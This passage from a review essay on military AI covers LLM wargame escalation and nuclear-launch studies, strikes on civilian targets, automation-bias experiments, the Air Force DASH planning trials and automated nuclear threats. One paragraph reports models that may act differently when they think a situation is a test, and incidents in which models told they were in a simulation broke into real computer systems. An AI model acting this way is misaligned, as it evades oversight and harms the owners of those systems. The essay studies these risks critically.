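Both results on the right are far more violent than those on the left, which suggests that the aim matters more than the menu. But the studies used different models, stories and lengths of play, so this is only a hint. The proposed experiment would vary only the aim and the menu. If nuclear use were common in all four cells, the tendency would come from the model itself, as Panda and Reddie's explanation implies. If it were common only in the two cells on the right, the aim would be the cause. Reliably distinguishing a 20% rate from a 40% rate takes about 80 runs per cell, or 320 in all, close to the few hundred the proposal suggests.

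Free-text moves need a referee to decide what happens, and the referee is often another AI. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI referees rule twice on 378 moves from a different exercise, using the same dice rolls each time. Between the two rulings, 14% to 16% of outcomes changed when the referees could rule freely, compared with 3% to 6% when they could only adjust a rulebook's decision. The experiment comparing menus with free text would need referees restricted to adjusting a rulebook's decision, because otherwise any difference it found might be noise in the judging.

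The design also wouldn't directly test the influence of training text, because the same model would play in all four cells. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with extra writing about restraint and ending wars, and have both play the same game.

### Same goal, different language

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, partly tested the training-text explanation by keeping the goal fixed and changing the language. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed nation on the last move of a scripted ten-round game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians. In one version the nation would lose unless it launched, in another the sides were level, and in the third the nation was about to win anyway.

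| Model and language | Launch needed to win | Sides level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, English | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs. Opus behaved as the theory about objectives predicts, launching only when it couldn't win otherwise. Sonnet's results differed between the two languages even though the strategic situation was the same, which fits the theory about training text. In a follow-up with the winning position and an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese, compared with 93% when told to reason in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and Sonnet did bring up moral costs that weren't in the prompt.

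That explanation doesn't cover everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but its rate rose from 53% in English to 100% in French and Portuguese. The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its language, since telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language or need.

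Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and their relative importance differs between models.

### Why this matters for giving AI the goal of a war

If the objective drives much of the escalation, a game in which models set their own aims is a poor guide to military use, because every military order contains an aim. An order to "reopen the strait within thirty days," for example, sets both a condition for victory and a deadline. That combination turned GPT-5.2 from the most passive player in Payne's tournament into one of the most dangerous.

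Keeping the AI as a tool would help only in part. A planning tool that ranks options by their chance of reopening the strait has the same objective as an agent, so it could still rank escalatory plans highest. But a commander can reject those plans, whereas an agent would carry them out. Changing how the aim is worded may help more. An order could require the system to reopen the strait within thirty days, take no action that risks a nuclear response, and report back if it can't do both. In Payne's games, a losing side had no such option to report failure.

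If training text is the main cause of the models' behavior in simulated crises, carefully worded instructions will help less, because a model would draw on the same text even when asked neutrally for options. Developers would have to change the model itself, and armed forces would need to check each new version.

### Reducing escalation

Some researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They tried two changes that any user could make: lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

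| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to weigh its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

A summary of research on escalation produced a much smaller reduction, of 8%. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear strikes fell from about six across all ten runs to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

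The results show that careless use can make a model look worse than it has to, but not that the problem is solved. The study covers one small model with ten runs per condition, and all the versions still escalated over the 14 days. The researchers also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that gave up everything would have scored very well, though no commander would use a planner that did this. Lowering the temperature only makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, so it doesn't help when that answer is to attack.

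### Attacks on civilian targets

A model can avoid escalation and still propose an unlawful strike. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would propose such strikes in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models broke the law-of-war rule that armed forces must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

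The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on. Drinkall assigned each strike an estimated civilian toll, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A reviewer who checked only the first day's target list would therefore underestimate the harm from later strikes.

These were general-purpose models without military training, no legal adviser was involved, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how a specialised military system would behave. The study compares the models with one another, not with human officers. Its most practical finding is that the models differed in how often they proposed bombing civilians, so a ministry that picks a model for its speed or price may also be choosing a higher or lower rate of such proposals.

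### From games to real crises

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree but think models are worth studying for their own sake, because models will probably advise the people who decide. Even as evidence about models, the games are limited because nobody can check the results against a real nuclear war. Running the same model a thousand times measures more precisely how it tends to behave, but doesn't show whether that behavior is sound. Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

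A deeper problem is that a model may behave differently if it thinks the crisis isn't real. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, so the study framed the decision as a move in an academic game. Its launch rates therefore come from models that had good reason to believe nobody would die. In a real headquarters, the same models might refuse to answer, or might choose to launch less often.

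A model deployed in a real headquarters might also fail to notice that it was real. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release model had considered in nearly every case that it might be in a test. In September Anthropic described incidents in which its models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real computer systems and discounted the signs that the systems were real. Neither finding is about war, but a military planning model will go through thousands of exercises for every real crisis, and the two may look almost the same to it because both arrive as text and data. If the model treats a real crisis as another exercise, its behaviour in war games could predict its behaviour in the crisis rather well.

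Telling the model that a crisis is real won't help it distinguish the crisis from a test, because test designers tell it the same thing. To find out whether a model behaves differently with real data, armed forces could run it on live intelligence during real but minor crises, without acting on its advice, and compare its proposals with those it made in exercises. Collecting enough cases would take years, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then.

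## Experiments and surveys on people who work with military AI

A commander can reject an AI system's plan only after noticing that something is wrong with it. Researchers have tested how well people notice such problems in military tasks, mostly by giving them bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias, or deferring too readily to a machine, can lead operators to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a threat because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). The Patriot crew that fired at a British Tornado in 2003 made an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to test for, and the recent military experiments don't cover them.

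People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable than they are. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

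### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest test of automation bias in a military task had 9,000 participants in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

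People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the quiz questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few real experts.

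In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for civilians. About half of that advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

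The two groups rejected correct advice in 44% and 45% of rounds, but these figures probably exaggerate their distrust. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice.

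Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but accept that they can't prove it. One reason for doubt is that people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict their errors once the analysis controlled for which group they were in. Another is that the civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

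Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% versus 4.6%). An officer should give more weight to a well-tested adviser if the description is true. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, and in a headquarters it may come from the company that sells the software.

### Decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the advice much harder to check. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images one after another, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemy fighters or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.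 The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants didn't know that its answers were random.

When the robot contradicted them, participants changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They still used some judgment, changing wrong answers more often than right ones. If they had changed both 58% of the time, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They changed their answer less often when they felt confident or had first seen civilians. A second experiment, with 423 people and robots on a screen, again found that most participants changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

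Holbrook and colleagues wanted to study a grave decision in which the person can't find out who is right, and did not intend to copy how the military identifies targets. An officer who has to approve a campaign plan often faces such a decision.

### A nuclear warning that contradicts the data

A smaller experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Participants went through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they were given 25 warning indicators and had less than two minutes to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

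Some participants also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. In the fifth crisis the indicators didn't look especially alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 11 of 35 (31.4%) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) among people without AI and 4 of 44 (9.1%) among those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra launches.

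The same experiment on two language models suggests that a second AI may be a poor check on the first. In the fifth crisis, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten when they received advice, but neither launched without it.

Some deference to a system that has been right four times is reasonable, because it may have noticed something the person missed. The experiment had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the readable data was misleading, so it can't show whether seeing a failure made people better judges of the AI or just more dismissive of it.

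| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | How often they followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | 702 young civilians | Yes, against a guide | About 18% |
| Aircraft identification | 236 cadets | Yes, against a guide | About 8% |
| Simulated drone strikes | 135 people | No, only from memory | 58% when the robot's random answer contradicted theirs |
| Nuclear warning | 113 people, in three groups | Partly, from 25 indicators | 31% launched, against 9% without AI |

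The experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but people deferred to the AI most often when they were least able to check its advice. That is a worrying sign for campaign plans, which are hard to check.

Unlike the drone and nuclear experiments, the aircraft experiment compared advice from an AI with the same advice from a human analyst. The source made little difference to civilians, who changed their answers in 12.1% of rounds after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from an analyst. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

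### The US Air Force's planning trials

The best-known trials of planning with AI are the US Air Force's three DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments of 2025. In each, software teams had about two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during a fight.

| Trial | People without AI | AI tools | Quality of the AI's output |
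|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Baseline run | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, July | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people, though a general said some plans would not work |
| DASH-3, September | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |

According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in DASH-1 worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Having half of the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

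The speed figures for DASH-2 vary widely. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that AI was 400 times faster per plan, based on the times in the table, which Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the trials, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

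The accounts also differ in tone about quality. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people. Claude said that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Both can be true if people also made many errors. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

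In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the courses of action from the best tool in DASH-3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people wrote. But this compares the best of several tools with a typical human result. Henley gives no figures for the other tools, and doesn't say how many plans the percentages cover or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

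Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their training and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, but the company with the best tool had already reformatted all of it for its software. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for real operations.

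Another limitation was that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 had involved weather, so the 97% may partly reflect an easier test.

The result still matters despite these caveats, because real wars also put staffs under pressure and give them problems they haven't trained for. Ohlund saw people forget or misremember information that the best tools retained. The software was probably better at this step for a hurried staff with an unfamiliar problem and clean data.

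The Air Force ran the trials and published the results through the public affairs office of one of its units. The team in charge is also developing the network that the tools are meant to join. Outsiders would find the results more convincing if the Air Force released the plans and let independent officers grade them. Park, Shim and Kim, who work on such planners in South Korea, note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) that public evaluations of complete systems remain limited.

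The trials continued in 2026. In May the Air Force linked three tools, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to write courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, a captain said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund also reported faster decisions, but the analysis was unfinished. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of a later trial, gives no figures for speed or quality.

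### Why speed and quality need separate measures

Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, an officer would face about 90 faulty options for every problem. An officer who tried to read all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, officers would look only at the options the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter more than the number of options or even the share that were valid.

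Checking can also use up the time that the software saves. If a tool drafts ten plans in eight seconds and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 50 minutes. A staff that writes three plans itself in 16 minutes already knows their weak points. The officer could check only the software's top plan and finish in five minutes, but would then be trusting the software to choose well.

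Errors compound when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and nobody catches a mistake before it reaches the next tool, the final output is right only about 73% of the time. A combined score for speed and quality could hide this, because the chain might still produce far more good plans per hour than people do. But a commander carries out only one plan, so he or she needs to know how likely it is to fail.

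The DASH figures measure whether forces could carry out a plan, not whether it serves the aim of the campaign or risks a wider war.

DASH participants came to trust the software within two weeks. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. The published DASH results don't include how often crews accepted a faulty plan, which would show whether the humans were an effective check on the software.

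### Giving up control on purpose

In most arguments for autonomy, the loss of human control is a drawback accepted in exchange for speed or numbers, but a government making a nuclear threat might see it as an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

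In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible by removing the option to back down. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically, and British and American intelligence confirm that Russia has switched it on.

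| British sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

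The wording of the scenario may have affected the results. The 2023 version included the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed it in 2024 because a person might be able to override a real system. In that version, the effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because the politicians were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge but did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates in that case, or that automation gave them a better excuse to retreat. Each politician also read both versions, which could have drawn attention to the difference.

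Some leaders might therefore be tempted to automate their threats, even though the added danger would far outweigh the benefit. Suppose automation lowers the chance that NATO intervenes from 47% to 42%, and that a human leader would carry out the threat one time in ten while the machine always would. The chance of nuclear use would rise from about 5% to 42%, even before counting false alarms. In 2023, members of the public put the chance of a mistaken launch 13 points higher with automation than without it.

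The threat also works only if the enemy believes it. A government could announce an automated system and secretly keep a person in charge. The experiment ruled this out by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was automated, which they would struggle to do in reality. Bluffing would be safer than automating, but if rivals expect a bluff, a government has more reason to actually automate.

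Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to automate dangerously when they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike. This suggests that better protection for a rival's retaliatory forces could make everyone safer. However, that confidence wouldn't remove the temptation to use automation for blackmail. Russia also has not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

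### What officers and the public say

Serving officers have answered surveys about AI, but little published evidence shows how they behave when it is wrong. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College used conjoint experiments, which ask people about invented systems with varying features, to see which features change their answers. In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), he varied nine features of AI-enhanced weapons, including how forces use them and who oversees them. Service members were generally doubtful about working with such machines in a war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on the machines' specifications, perceived effectiveness, and regulation.

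In an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that trust in AI advice on strategic decisions again depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The officers were more experienced than West Point cadets, but they were judging descriptions of AI rather than actual advice.

People's stated trust in a system may also be a poor guide to whether they will approve it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. They might do so because a rival is fielding something similar or they see no better option. Officers could therefore seem much keener on a weapon in a survey that asks whether they would approve it than in one that asks whether they trust it.

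Kahn and colleagues asked cadets and civilians to agree or disagree with statements about AI, then subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Their results show that a single word in a statement can greatly affect how people respond.

| Statement | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
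| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| Worried about the dangers of AI | +36.2 | +16.2 |

The cadets were less inclined than civilians to see AI as sinister but more inclined to see it as dangerous. Both views make sense for people who expect to work with machines that can fail without any malicious intent.

Surveys of the public about autonomous weapons have a similar problem. Schwartz and Horowitz describe public opposition to these weapons as high but malleable. People are more willing to accept them if the question says that an enemy already has them. In a trust dilemma, the best choice depends on what the rival does, so a sensible person would answer the two questions differently, and views that change this way aren't necessarily shallow. If a poll doesn't say what the enemy has, each person has to guess, and some of the disagreement in the results may be about the enemy rather than the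 weapons.

### From a short survey to a real headquarters

Online samples can be large, but few participants have ever had to identify a target. In the nuclear experiment, 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests on sergeants, on mid-career and senior officers, and on teams, since a headquarters rarely relies on one person.

Real danger could make people more or less careful. An officer who knows that a mistake will kill someone may study the evidence harder than a volunteer who wants to finish a survey, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But real crises bring fatigue, fear and far more than 25 indicators, which all tempt people to rely on software instead of their own judgment.

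Short tasks probably understate the problem in one respect. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, while a system in service should be right much more often. People make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations has less reason to check the next one closely. In the nuclear experiment, four good forecasts were enough to change people's behaviour.

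The aircraft and drone experiments also differ from a system like Maven in when people see the advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they had a judgment to defend. An officer using a system like Maven has no such earlier judgment, because the software marks a possible target before the officer considers it.
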